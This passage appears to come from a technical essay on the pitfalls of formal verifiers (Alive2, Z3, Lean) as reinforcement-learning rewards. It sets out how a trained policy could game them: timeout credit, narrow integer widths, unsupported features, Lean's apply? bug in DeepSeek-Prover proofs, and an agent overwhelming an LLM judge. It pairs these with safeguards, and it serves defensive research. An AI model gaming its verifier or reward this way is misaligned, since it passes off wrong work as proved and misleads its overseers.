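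But separate bounds extended what Alive2 could verify for only 22 of 119 functions in a suite of compiler tests, 5 of 56 in the SQLite database, and 4 of 86 in an audio encoder. They made no difference in two compression programs, mainly because Alive2 timed out regardless of the bounds.

A designer could also vary the bound at random for each check, so that the policy can't rely on a fixed limit. Suppose each check draws a bound from 2 to 9 with equal probability. A program that first goes wrong in its third iteration passes only when the draw is 2, or one time in eight. A program that first goes wrong in its ninth iteration passes seven times in eight, and one that first goes wrong in its tenth always passes. Random bounds take less computation on average than a fixed bound of 9, but they catch fewer faults and still leave every iteration past the ninth unchecked.

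They also add noise, since a correct program might pass at a small bound and time out at a large one. Under GRPO, all outputs for the same task should at least use the same draw, or identical programs could receive different advantages. Jelvani and colleagues randomised their search to cover more runs, not to stop a policy from exploiting the verifier, so their results don't show how well this defence would work in training.

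### Integer widths and missing features

Alive2 checks integers at one width at a time. Liao and colleagues point out that a rewrite meant for every width needs a separate check at each, and a rewrite involving several widths needs one for each combination. Checking one width is enough if the code will run only at that width. Checking a smaller width to save time is risky because the result may not hold at the width the code uses.

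Using smaller integers is tempting because multiplication and division take much longer to check as integers grow. For unsigned integers, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. When Liao and colleagues gave this fact to Alive2 at 32 bits, Alive2 had not produced a result after two hours. At 8 bits there are only 65,536 pairs of values to consider. But an unsigned 8-bit number never exceeds 255, so a policy could put anything inside a branch that runs only when `x > 255`, and the code would still pass an 8-bit check.

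Unsupported language features create other gaps. In 2021 Alive2 modelled 54 of LLVM's 258 general-purpose built-in operations and 117 of the 463 library functions that LLVM recognizes, some only in part. It treats a call to an unsupported built-in operation as a call to an unknown function, which might return any value and change any memory. If the solver then finds a violation that depends on the unknown function, Alive2 reports neither a proof nor a bug, and lists the features that prevented a verdict. It skips some functions, such as those containing function pointers. Inconclusive results and skipped functions do no harm by themselves, but a scoring rule that gives a reward whenever Alive2 reports no bug would reward both.

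Some simplifications can produce a false "proved". LLVM allows a value to be partly undefined, with some bits fixed and others arbitrary. Alive2 considers only arguments that are fully defined or fully undefined, because the partial cases would make the search vastly larger. The 2021 version also assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even when the function has their address. Lopes and colleagues expected the first simplification to hide few bugs. That is a reasonable guess for a compiler's output but less so for a policy's, because training reinforces any incorrect output that the verifier accepts.

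The translation also has to define what each instruction means, and people sometimes disagree about that. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible meanings for one interaction between LLVM instructions and undefined values, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. A proof holds only under the meaning the tool's developers chose.

A mistake in the translation can even make the premises contradictory, which has the same effect as `assume false`. Alive2 guards against this by first checking whether any precondition is always false. The same check would be worth adding to other verifiers used as rewards, since it needs only one extra query to test whether the premises can all hold at once.

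### Bugs in the solver

Alive2's verdicts also depend on Z3, the solver it calls, and Z3 has bugs. Researchers find them by fuzzing, which means generating many unusual formulas and looking for crashes or wrong answers. A soundness bug makes a solver return "satisfiable" for an unsatisfiable formula, or the reverse.

*Once4All* (2025) used language models to write the programs that generate the formulas. It found four soundness bugs across Z3 and cvc5, another widely used solver, and six bugs in which a solver returned values that do not satisfy the formula. Among all the bugs it found in Z3, three had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

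The most recent campaign, in *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), lasted six months and produced 20 bug reports for each solver. Developers confirmed 37 of the 40 and had fixed 26 by publication in October. These totals cover bugs of every kind, including crashes, which cannot produce a false proof. In one soundness bug, Z3 wrongly answered "satisfiable" for a formula that combined integers with a cosine. That error would make the reward reject a correct program; it would accept an incorrect one only if the solver wrongly answered "unsatisfiable".

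Soundness bugs exist, and some bugs survive for years, but we can't tell from these counts how likely a given verdict is to be false. Fuzzers are designed to generate strange formulas, and a verifier for integer programs is unlikely to produce one containing a cosine. A policy can influence the formula only through the program it writes. Loop bounds and missing features are probably the greater danger, because a policy can reach them with ordinary code.

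### Can a policy trick a proof checker?

According to Gupta and Joshi, Srivastava and Aggarwal argue in an earlier survey that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Lean provides the best evidence on this claim, although it is not an SMT verifier. In Lean, the policy writes the proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks it. Ordinary proofs need no solver to search for a violation, and a proof about a loop can cover any number of iterations, so most of the faults described so far don't apply. But as with SMT verifiers, the formal statement may be wrong, and other software stands between the checker's result and the reward.

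In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for both by running automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them backed by a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample to the statement. Many of the versions are copies of one another and most warnings are only suspicions, so these figures aren't error rates. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398. The checks flagged 199 axioms there, and a prover can "prove" anything stated as an axiom just by citing it.

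Even a small mistake can make a theorem trivial to prove. One problem in CombiBench, another benchmark, concerned an infinite word that repeats with period N. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but its author forgot to exclude zero. Every word repeats with period zero, so the premises contradicted each other and any conclusion followed from them.

Such errors can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems that were impossible as stated, and neither solved any. After corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In a different benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores.

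A trained prover may already have benefited from an error of this kind. On the Lean community's forum, Rute and Zhu (2025) discussed a wrongly formalised problem that the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved by deriving a contradiction. Zhu suggested that the model may have learned to exploit such errors during reinforcement learning. The kernel was correct to accept the proof, which was valid for the statement as formalised.

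### The DeepSeek proofs that Lean never checked

The same prover also got Lean to accept invalid proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes two models, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, whose training included GRPO with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. The large model solved 49 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench, and the small one solved 13 that the large one had missed. The paper presented the small model's result as "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and noted that this model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which the large model did not use.

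Lean users soon suspected another explanation. Rute (2025) pointed out that these functions could set off a bug when combined with a command called `apply?`, and asked the developers to recheck all their proofs. The command searches Lean's library for useful lemmas while someone is writing a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain what happened when it stayed in a finished one:

1. `apply?` filled the gap in the proof with a placeholder, without recording an error.
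2. The cardinal functions caused a mismatch between levels of Lean's type system.
3. Lean stopped processing the theorem before reaching the step that would have sent it to the kernel and warned about the placeholder.
4. Lean reported no errors, so the evaluation counted the theorem as proved.

DeepSeek ran its experiments on Lean 4.9.0, and Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three affected proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. This doesn't mean that all 13 extra solutions were false.

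It is less clear that reinforcement learning taught the model the trick. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search in Lean, says only that the small model "might have learned" to exploit the command, which fits the evidence better. Before reinforcement learning, the small model had trained on proofs that earlier models had produced and Lean had accepted, and these could have included a false proof. The large model, which trained on the same kind of reward, apparently did not learn the trick. To show which stage was responsible, one would have to count how often the small model used the trick before and after each stage.

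An absence of error messages does not show that a check took place. Dafny, for example, reported "success" on an empty file. An SMT reward should require positive evidence that the verifier checked every obligation in the task.

### Faults found in Lean in 2026

The kernel itself can also fail, though the DeepSeek proofs don't show this because they never reached it. In July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that let a malicious program running in the kernel's process make the kernel accept a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin had found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers noted that such a program already had simpler ways to cheat, and that the bug did not affect comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

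A second, worse bug was in Lean's kernel. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of how Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, that relied on this bug. The developers fixed it within an hour of receiving a report. According to Lean's release notes, the bug worked even against comparator.

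*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed a nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept. The cause was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings. Trail of Bits came across it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new way of reviewing code.

So the claim that a policy cannot trick a proof checker is not literally true. Fooling a kernel is still hard, and none of these three faults came from a policy gaming its reward during training. But AI models helped find all three, so a capable policy might find such a fault too, particularly if it can submit arbitrary Lean code that runs alongside the kernel.

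### What the safeguards catch and what they cost

No single safeguard covers every route to a false or misleading "proved".

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bound | Faults up to the new bound | Later faults | More timeouts, especially with nested loops |
| Random bound | Some faults up to the maximum | Faults past the maximum | Noisier rewards |
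| Second solver | A false "unsatisfiable" from the first solver | Errors in the formula itself | Another solver run |
| Proof certificate | A false "unsatisfiable" | Errors in the formula itself | Slower solving, plus the check |
| Unbounded proof on a sample | Faults at any iteration or width | Bad specifications, outputs outside the sample | Minutes of work per output |

The last three need to run only on outputs that are about to earn reward, because they guard against unsound acceptance. If one output in ten passes, a second solver adds one run for every ten outputs. The second solver helps only if the two fail on different formulas. Lean's experience is partly encouraging, because an independently written checker called nanoda did not share the July kernel bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda, so a determined attacker can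 sometimes defeat two checkers together.

For some kinds of formula, solvers such as cvc5 can produce a certificate that records the reasoning behind an "unsatisfiable" answer. A much smaller program can check each step, which avoids the need to trust a second large solver. Shortcuts in the checker can undo this benefit. Lean's `native_decide` command, for example, speeds up proofs by running compiled code, which means trusting the whole compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have let people use it to prove false statements, and advise evaluators to ban or restrict it.

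Neither a second solver nor a certificate would have caught the array edit. The formula for two iterations really is unsatisfiable, so both would have confirmed the wrong verdict.

An unbounded proof could catch it. Trivet, a tool by Liao and colleagues, has a language model write a Lean proof that an optimisation is valid for every width or every number of iterations, while a second process looks for a counterexample. It proved all 60 valid loop-free optimisations in their tests, in 684 seconds on average. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 with a fixed width, and took less than a second for each of the 15 easiest. Trivet also proved all 14 valid optimisations that involved loops, in about half an hour each on average, and refuted 13 of the 14 invalid ones. Trivet handles only optimisations that entirely remove a single simple loop, so it could not yet check the nested loops in the array example.

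At these speeds, an unbounded proof can't replace the bounded check as the reward. Tan's Dafny run made about 200,000 verifier calls, and at 684 seconds per proof, proving them all one after another would take more than four years. Proving a 1% sample would take about 16 days, or half a day on 32 machines. A counterexample in the sample shows that the bounded verifier accepted something unsound and gives the designer an input for tracing the cause. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the acceptance may or may not be sound, so the designer should count those cases separately instead of treating them as errors.

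## Scoring timeouts and unknown verdicts

When a verifier returns "unknown", the designer can have the training code score the program as a failure, give it partial credit, score it as a pass, drop it from the update, or send it to another checker. This choice can matter even though unknown verdicts may be rare when training starts. The policy generates the programs being checked, so training can make unknown verdicts common by shifting the policy toward programs that are harder to check.

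### One example under different scores

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of output. The verifier proves 90% of the correct outputs and times out on the other 10%. It refutes all the simple wrong outputs. It times out on 95% of the wrong outputs that are hard for the solver and refutes the other 5%. A hard wrong output might be a function of two 64-bit integers that returns a wrong result only when their product equals one particular large number. To find the violation, the solver would in effect have to factor that number.

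If a proof earns 1 and a refutation earns 0, the expected rewards are:

| A timeout earns | Correct output | Simple wrong output | Hard wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

Correct outputs earn the most in every row, so a policy that could always write them would have no reason to do anything else. But a policy in training often can't. Say an honest attempt is correct with probability p and is otherwise a simple wrong output. If a timeout earns u, the honest attempt earns p × (0.90 + 0.10u) on average, and a hard wrong output earns 0.95u. The hard wrong output therefore pays better whenever

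```
p  <  0.95u / (0.90 + 0.10u)
```

The threshold is 95% if the reward for a timeout is 1, 50% if it is 0.5, and about 10% if it is 0.1. The incentive to stall the solver is strongest on the tasks the policy is least likely to solve.

Scoring a timeout as a failure removes this incentive, and the policy learns to write programs that the solver can settle in time. This is mostly welcome, but it also penalises some correct programs for how they are written. If one correct way to write a function times out 60% of the time and another only 10%, their expected rewards are 0.40 and 0.90. The policy will come to favour the second even if the first runs faster. If every correct solution to a task times out, the policy can't learn the task from this reward.

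A designer might inspect some timeouts before training, find that most of the programs are correct, and decide to score timeouts as passes. Training on that reward can make the finding false, because it also rewards wrong programs that time out. In the example, suppose the policy starts out writing 50% correct outputs, 49% simple wrong ones and 1% hard wrong ones. About 84% of its timeouts then come from correct programs. If training shifts the mix to 50% correct, 25% simple wrong and 25% hard wrong, that share falls to 17%.

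I know of no published run in which a policy learned to make an SMT solver time out for reward, but something similar happened with a different kind of checker.

*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes training an agent on a reward that relied partly on a language model as judge. On some search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its one expected action, which overwhelmed the judge and caused it to pass wrong outputs. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this.

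*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that generous errors do more harm than strict ones. The researchers trained a small model to explain access-control decisions, using deliberately faulty rewards, and also computed the true score of every output. Under one generous reward, the measured score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. At the same rate of ranking errors, generous rewards did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. That ratio comes from four faulty rewards, none of which involved timeouts. Generous rewards again did more damage in repeat runs, but the results were too noisy to confirm the size of the ratio.

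Some designers go further and make a timeout worse than a failure. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs about security protocols. Its reward subtracts 1 for every step, and more for slow steps and for reaching a hard time limit. This suits proof search, where slow steps are undesirable, but it would be risky as a reward for programs. If a timeout receives −1 and the other seven outputs in a group of eight are refuted, GRPO gives the timeout an advantage of −2.65 and each refuted output +0.38. Training would then favour programs known to be wrong over one that may be right.

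### Why small partial credit is no protection

Partial credit looks like a cautious compromise, and in expected reward it is. GRPO, however, divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight wrong outputs in which one times out and earns c, while the verifier refutes the other seven:

```
mean                     =  c/8
standard deviation       =  c × √7 / 8
advantage of the timeout =  (c − c/8) / (c × √7 / 8)  =  √7  ≈  2.65
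```

The c cancels. A timeout that earns 0.5, or 0.01, gets the same advantage as one that earns 1, and the same as a lone correct program would get for a proof. The size of the credit matters only when the group also contains a proof:

| A timeout earns | Its advantage if the other seven are refuted | Its advantage if one is proved and six are refuted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | +2.65 | −0.11 |
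| 0.5 | +2.65 | +0.90 |
| 1 | +2.65 | +1.73 |

So a credit of 0.1 does little harm on tasks that the policy can already solve sometimes, but it acts as a full reward on tasks that the policy can't solve. Groups with a timeout and no correct output need not be rare. If 1% of a policy's outputs are wrong and hard enough to time out, and none are correct, about one group in fourteen contains a timeout, and training on each of those groups makes such outputs more likely.

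The difference in reward between a timeout and a refutation is what matters. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives a compiled program 0.1 whether the verifier refutes it or times out, so this credit creates no difference between the two. Giving credit for individual proof obligations is also safer than giving credit for the timeout itself. If the verifier proves three obligations and times out on a fourth, the program can receive credit for the three.

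Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, used a reward that does contain the gap. Their models translate English into assertions, which are formal statements about how a hardware design must behave. A checker built on Z3 tests whether the generated assertion and a reference assertion imply each other within a bound. Their GRPO reward gives 1 for equivalence, 0.6 or 0.4 for an implication in only one direction, and 0.15 for an "unsupported" verdict if the assertion is well formed.

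"Unsupported" includes both timeouts and assertions that something eventually happens, which a bounded check can't settle. Zou and colleagues gave these outputs credit to rank them above malformed text, but the credit also ranks them above well-formed assertions that the checker has rejected. On a task where every other attempt fails, a policy could get an advantage of +2.65 by inserting an "eventually" that the checker can't handle.

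There is no sign that this happened. None of the eight GRPO configurations beat the starting model on the checker's strict test, but they differed in reward, data and other settings all at once, so their results are little evidence of what the 0.15 did. Zou and colleagues did notice the cancellation in a separate training method that weights outputs by verdict, where an output's weight cancels if it is the only one that survives for its task.

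A designer who wants to give timeouts partial credit can leave out the division by the standard deviation, as some variants of GRPO do. A lone timeout with a reward of 0.1 then gets an advantage of 0.0875, a tenth of what a lone proof would get. This weakens the push towards wrong outputs that are hard to check, but doesn't eliminate it. Withholding partial credit from any group without a proof removes that push on unsolved tasks.

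### Rewards that start from full marks

Some reward code scores a timeout as a pass without anyone having chosen that rule. It typically looks like this:

```
errors = the problems the verifier reported before it stopped
reward = 1 if errors is empty, otherwise 0
```

If the verifier times out before reporting a problem, crashes, or fails to parse the program, the list of problems stays empty and the program receives the full reward. The scoring is flawed because the reward starts at 1 by default and falls only when the verifier reports a problem.

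*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) shows how many programs such a default could affect. The study ran ESBMC, a bounded checker for C and C++, on 8,918 programs and recorded five separate verdicts: success, failure, parse error, timeout and internal error. ESBMC could not parse 5,039 of the programs, or 56.5%. The main cause was a single line that includes the header file `bits/stdc++.h`, which conflicts with ESBMC's own models of the standard library. Editing the programs reduced parse errors to 26.0%.

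Parse errors did no harm in the study because it recorded them separately. A reward based only on reported violations would have given full marks to all 5,039 programs, and a policy trained on it could have learned to add that one line to every program.

Graded rewards can have the same fault. Ma and colleagues score partial proofs by subtracting the number of failed obligations from the number required, so a run that ends before the verifier reports any failures gets a perfect score. They prevent this for programs that don't compile by scoring them zero. Anyone who reuses the formula needs a similar rule for timeouts and crashes.

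The fix is to start the reward at zero and add to it only for a verdict the verifier returned. The code should list every known verdict and stop with an error on any other, since a new release of the verifier may add one. A quick test is to run the reward with a time limit too short for any verdict, once on a correct program and once on a wrong one. Both should get the score the designer chose for "unknown".

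A prover's failure is also ambiguous in tasks where "unknown" can be the right answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems in which the premises may imply a statement, contradict it, or leave it open. If the prover can neither prove nor refute the statement, the statement may be open, or the prover may have missed a proof. *VeriLogic* therefore gives no verification reward for an answer of "unknown" and compares it with the answer key instead.

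### A training run that scored timeouts as failures

Fang, Kang and colleagues, in *LLM-VeriOpt*, presented at the compiler conference CGO in early 2026, report how often verdicts were inconclusive before and after training. They trained Qwen-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to imitate and then improve on InstCombine, the part of LLVM that replaces short sequences of instructions with cheaper ones. The model receives an unoptimised function and writes a new version, and Alive2 checks that the two are equivalent. The basic reward is:

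```
r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

t = 1 if the response follows the required format, otherwise 0
a = 1 if Alive2 proves the new code equivalent, otherwise 0
m = 1 if the new code exactly matches InstCombine's output, otherwise 0
b = textual similarity to InstCombine's output, from 0 to 1
```

This produces the following ranking:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 to 1 |
| Right format, but refuted, invalid or inconclusive | 1 to 2 |
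| Proved equivalent | 2 to 3 |
| Proved equivalent and identical to InstCombine's output | 4 |

Under this formula, an inconclusive verdict leaves a at 0, so an output that makes Alive2 time out earns no more than a refuted output that is equally similar to the reference.

Fang and colleagues also removed training functions for which Alive2 timed out on InstCombine's reference output or found it wrong, leaving 34,190 pairs. Without this step, the reward would have favoured returning the input unchanged over reproducing the reference on functions where the reference timed out. A policy that reproduced the reference perfectly would have earned 2 instead of 4, while one that returned the input unchanged, which is usually easy to prove equivalent, would have earned slightly more than 2.

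Fang and colleagues combined failed attempts from a first GRPO run with Alive2's error messages to make examples for supervised fine-tuning. A second GRPO run used the reward above, plus a reward for predicting Alive2's response. The last run rewarded speed, but only for outputs that Alive2 proved equivalent and that were faster than the original, so timeouts, refuted outputs and copies of the input all scored zero.

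The results on 4,386 test functions were:

| Alive2's result | Untrained | After correctness training | After speed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 73.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| (of which copies of the input) | (56.8%) | (1.4%) | (1.5%) |
| Refuted | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The untrained model's 73.2% proof rate is almost meaningless as a measure of skill, because 56.8 points of it came from copying the input, even though InstCombine found something to improve in every test function. Only 16.4% of the outputs were both changed and proved. The first GRPO run had a lower proof rate, 50.1%, because it tried to optimise the code, so it would have looked like a step backwards to anyone watching only that rate. The final model made the code about 2.3 times as fast, nearly matching InstCombine, according to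 an estimate based on instruction costs.

Inconclusive verdicts stayed near 1.5% throughout, but when the policy did change the code, the result became easier for Alive2 to settle. The overall rate includes copies, which are easy to prove, and invalid code, which never reaches the solver. Without those two groups, 64 of the untrained model's 969 outputs were inconclusive (6.6%), compared with 72 of 4,166 (1.7%) after correctness training.

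We would hope for this result when timeouts score as failures, but it doesn't show that the scoring rule was responsible, because Fang and colleagues did not train a second model under a different rule. Their policy also had little opportunity to cause timeouts, since the functions were short, InstCombine makes no complex changes to loops, and the filtering had already removed functions whose reference solution timed out. The percentages come from one output per test function, produced by always taking the most probable next token, so they could miss a trick that appeared only in some of the outputs sampled during training.

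A low rate of inconclusive verdicts also does not mean that false proofs are rare. Fang and colleagues found a couple of test cases that Alive2 got wrong, probably because of its limits on loops.

*Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller and colleagues, 2025) scores solver outcomes in much the same way. Its model, WARP, receives formulas describing the inputs that make a program run longest at small input sizes, and must write the formula for a larger size. Z3 searches for values that satisfy the model's formula but not the reference, and then for the reverse. The output gets 0.1 for the right format, and a further 0.9 only if both searches return "unsatisfiable". A timeout therefore gets the same reward as a wrong formula.

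Training raised accuracy to 41.1%, from 9.8% for the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. Koh and colleagues capped the input size at 30 so that Z3 could handle the test problems. The cap keeps the reference manageable, but it can't guarantee a verdict because the policy writes the other half of each query. They do not report how many timeouts occurred.

The size of WARP's format bonus also cancels out. Training used groups of 16, and if only one output in a group has the right format and none is correct, its 0.1 bonus produces an advantage of +3.87. A lone correct formula among well-formatted wrong ones gets the same advantage. This is harmless, even useful, because the designers wanted the right format, but the same arithmetic would reinforce unwanted timeouts if they earned a similar bonus.

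Ma and colleagues likewise report a timeout to the policy as a failure to verify. Their policy can submit several times, but within a training step a cache returns the earlier verdict for an identical program, so the policy can't keep resubmitting the same program until the solver happens to finish. It can still make a trivial edit and try again, which is a fairly harmless way to recover from a timeout if the program is correct.

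### Dropping undecided outputs

Dropping an output means leaving it out of the group's mean and standard deviation as well as the update. Suppose that in a group of eight the verifier proves three outputs, refutes three and times out on two:

| Rule | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score timeouts as failures | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Drop timeouts | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |

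Dropping undecided outputs never directly reinforces a timeout. If a group contains only refuted and undecided outputs, the remaining scores are all zero and the group produces no update, which avoids the problem with partial credit. Dropping also doesn't penalize correct programs that the solver can't decide.

But a wrong program can avoid the penalty by timing out. In the worked example, the verifier refutes every simple wrong output but only one in twenty hard ones. Training therefore penalizes simple mistakes about twenty times as often, and hard ones are likely to make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. The incentive toward hard mistakes is weaker than under partial credit, because a timeout avoids the penalty but earns no reward.

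In their other training method, Zou and colleagues dropped unsupported outputs and trained the model to imitate a larger one on outputs that the checker at least partly accepted. They also compared each reference assertion with itself, which tests what the checker can decide. Even then, the checker returned no verdict on 12 of 79 human-written tasks, 11 times because the assertion used "eventually" and once because of a timeout. No output on those tasks, however good, could have earned a proof.

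Their data also show that a bounded checker can fail to prove many correct outputs. JasperGold, a commercial verifier, accepted 56 of the starting model's 79 assertions. The Z3-based checker had proved only 20 of those and had labelled the other 36 one-sided, unsupported or rejected. A reward for proofs alone would have withheld full marks from nearly two thirds of the correct assertions. However, JasperGold confirmed all 20 that the checker proved, and all 124 that it proved on a second benchmark.

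Researchers also drop undecided cases when they evaluate models. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce PeepholeBench in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* to test whether coding agents can add missing optimisations to LLVM. They count a rewrite as valid if Alive2 proves it correct and a separate tool predicts no slowdown. If Alive2 reaches no verdict and the other tool predicts no slowdown, they exclude the case from every analysis. They also exclude whole tasks in which more than 10% of the test cases are inconclusive.

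Excluding inconclusive cases is reasonable for comparing finished agents. The comparison with human developers drops a case for everyone if Alive2 is inconclusive on anyone's rewrite, so no agent gains by being hard to check. The agents also weren't training on the score. A score that excludes inconclusive cases would be misleading as a measure of progress during training. A policy with 90 proved outputs, 5 refuted and 5 undecided scores 94.7% on the decided cases. If its 5 refuted outputs became undecided instead, it would score 100% without writing any more correct programs.

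Exclusions can also leave very little to measure. *Decalage* (2026) used ESBMC on C++ code written by small language models, dropping functions that ESBMC didn't support and setting aside violations in ESBMC's own library models. Those violations made up 96 of the 123 in the first round. The paper cautions that the remaining verdicts describe a subset of code that was already a small part of what the models wrote. Anyone who drops undecided outputs should report how many there were next to the score.

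### Sending undecided outputs to another checker

A second checker can separate correct programs that time out from wrong ones, which no fixed score for timeouts can do. Suppose it proves half of the correct outputs that time out in the worked example and never accepts a wrong one, and the remaining timeouts score zero. Correct outputs then average 0.95, the same as with half credit for timeouts, while hard wrong outputs score zero instead of averaging 0.475.

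LLM2Cert, the system by Cao and colleagues that checks mathematical certificates for control systems, works this way, although it doesn't train a model. It sends most obligations to SMT solvers with a limit of 30 seconds. If the solvers neither prove nor refute an obligation, a language model tries to prove it in Lean. The model can write the proof but can't change the statement, and an audit rejects placeholders and extra axioms. If the model runs out of time or attempts, the certificate remains unresolved, and LLM2Cert doesn't accept it.

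The undecided verdicts include δ-sat, which the solver dReal returns when a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution. This neither proves nor refutes the original obligation, but some older tools accept certificates on a δ-sat verdict. Of 19 systems that earlier methods had verified under their own conditions, eight failed a strict recheck, four of them because the solver could return only δ-sat. Reward code that searches a solver's output for "sat" could make the opposite mistake and treat δ-sat as a refutation.

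LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 57 using SMT solvers alone and 60 using Lean alone. Of the 296 obligations in the 81 certificates, SMT solvers proved 253 and Lean proved 43. The solvers had timed out on 13 of those 43 and returned a δ-sat verdict on 8, and the other 22 went straight to Lean.

Cao and colleagues ran SMT solvers and Lean separately on the 81 certificates, with up to 900 seconds per obligation. The SMT solvers verified all 41 certificates for systems described by polynomials, while Lean verified 30. For the other systems, which involve functions such as cosines, Lean verified 34 of 40 certificates and the SMT solvers 18. Raising the solvers' limit from 30 to 900 seconds per obligation increased their total only from 58 to 59. An unknown verdict can mean that the solver lacks a suitable method, in which case a different checker helps more than extra time.

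However, Lean was much slower, averaging 512 seconds on the polynomial systems it verified, compared with less than 2 for the solvers. In training, the policy would also influence how much work the second checker gets. Between the two mixes of outputs described earlier, the share that times out rises from 6% to 29%, so the second checker's workload grows almost fivefold.

The second checker must also be harder to fool than the first. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with several kinds of verifier, using GPT-4o as an independent judge. With one of these verifiers, a small fine-tuned language model, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's score after about 450 iterations. If a reward sends every timeout to a checker like that, a policy can first make the solver time out and then get a wrong answer accepted by the language model. A proof checked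 by Lean's kernel is a much safer basis for overturning a timeout.

Some outputs will remain undecided even after a second check, and they still need a score. Zero is the safest default, provided the designer logs timeouts separately from refutations. The designer can then see if the share of timeouts is rising, even though both verdicts earn the same reward.

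## Setting the time limit

Scoring timeouts as zero wrongly rejects correct programs that are slow to check, which pushes the policy toward programs that are faster to check. The time limit determines how strong this pressure is.

Suppose a policy solves a task correctly every time, using one of two styles with equal probability. Within the limit, the verifier proves 95% of programs in the quick style and 60% in the slow style. The average reward is 0.775, and the average advantages under GRPO are roughly:

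```
standard deviation  =  √(0.775 × 0.225)       ≈   0.42
quick style         =  (0.95 − 0.775) / 0.42  ≈  +0.42
slow style          =  (0.60 − 0.775) / 0.42  ≈  −0.42
```

Training discourages the slow style even though every program written in it is correct. As a simple model, suppose each round of training multiplies a style's share by its average reward and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

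| Round | Share of quick style | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.95 |

The policy's outputs were correct from the start, so the rising reward doesn't reflect any gain in correctness. A longer limit weakens the drift toward the quick style if it mostly helps the slow style. For example, if it raised the proof rates to 97% for the quick style and 90% for the slow one, the quick style would make up only 68% of outputs after ten rounds.

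### When the drift helps and when it hurts

Developers of verified software often deliberately write proofs that the solver can check quickly. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) reports what the team behind vWasm, a verified compiler, said when asked why its proofs were so dependable. The team had switched off the solver's methods for products of variables, removed facts that a proof didn't need, and used fewer statements of the form "for every x". A policy that learns similar habits writes proofs that take less computation to check and break less often.

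The drift does harm when the style that is slower to verify has an advantage that the specification leaves out, such as faster execution or generality. Komodo, a piece of security software, has one verified version written in Dafny and another built with a framework that requires a fixed bound on every loop and recursive function. The second version has more dependable proofs but fewer features. A tight time limit could lead a policy to make the same tradeoff, for example by favouring a fixed-size table over a structure that can grow.

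A policy can't refuse a task, but it can often choose how large a change to attempt. In code optimisation, a small rewrite that the verifier can verify within the time limit gets a higher reward than a large one that times out.

### An experiment with four limits

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) compared time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. They trained STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples using a variant of GRPO. Each proof that Lean accepted received a reward of 1, and individual steps of rejected proofs received small penalties. Proofs that timed out received no reward.

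The 5-second limit gave the worst results. The longer limits did much better, with 15 seconds the best overall, and 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. Kim and Yun plot these comparisons and give exact scores only for 15 seconds:

| Problems solved | Before training | After training with a 15-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, 32 attempts each | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| MiniF2F, 64 attempts each | 56.7% | 59.2% |
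| ProofNet, 32 attempts each | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| ProofNet, 64 attempts each | 19.1% | 19.0% |

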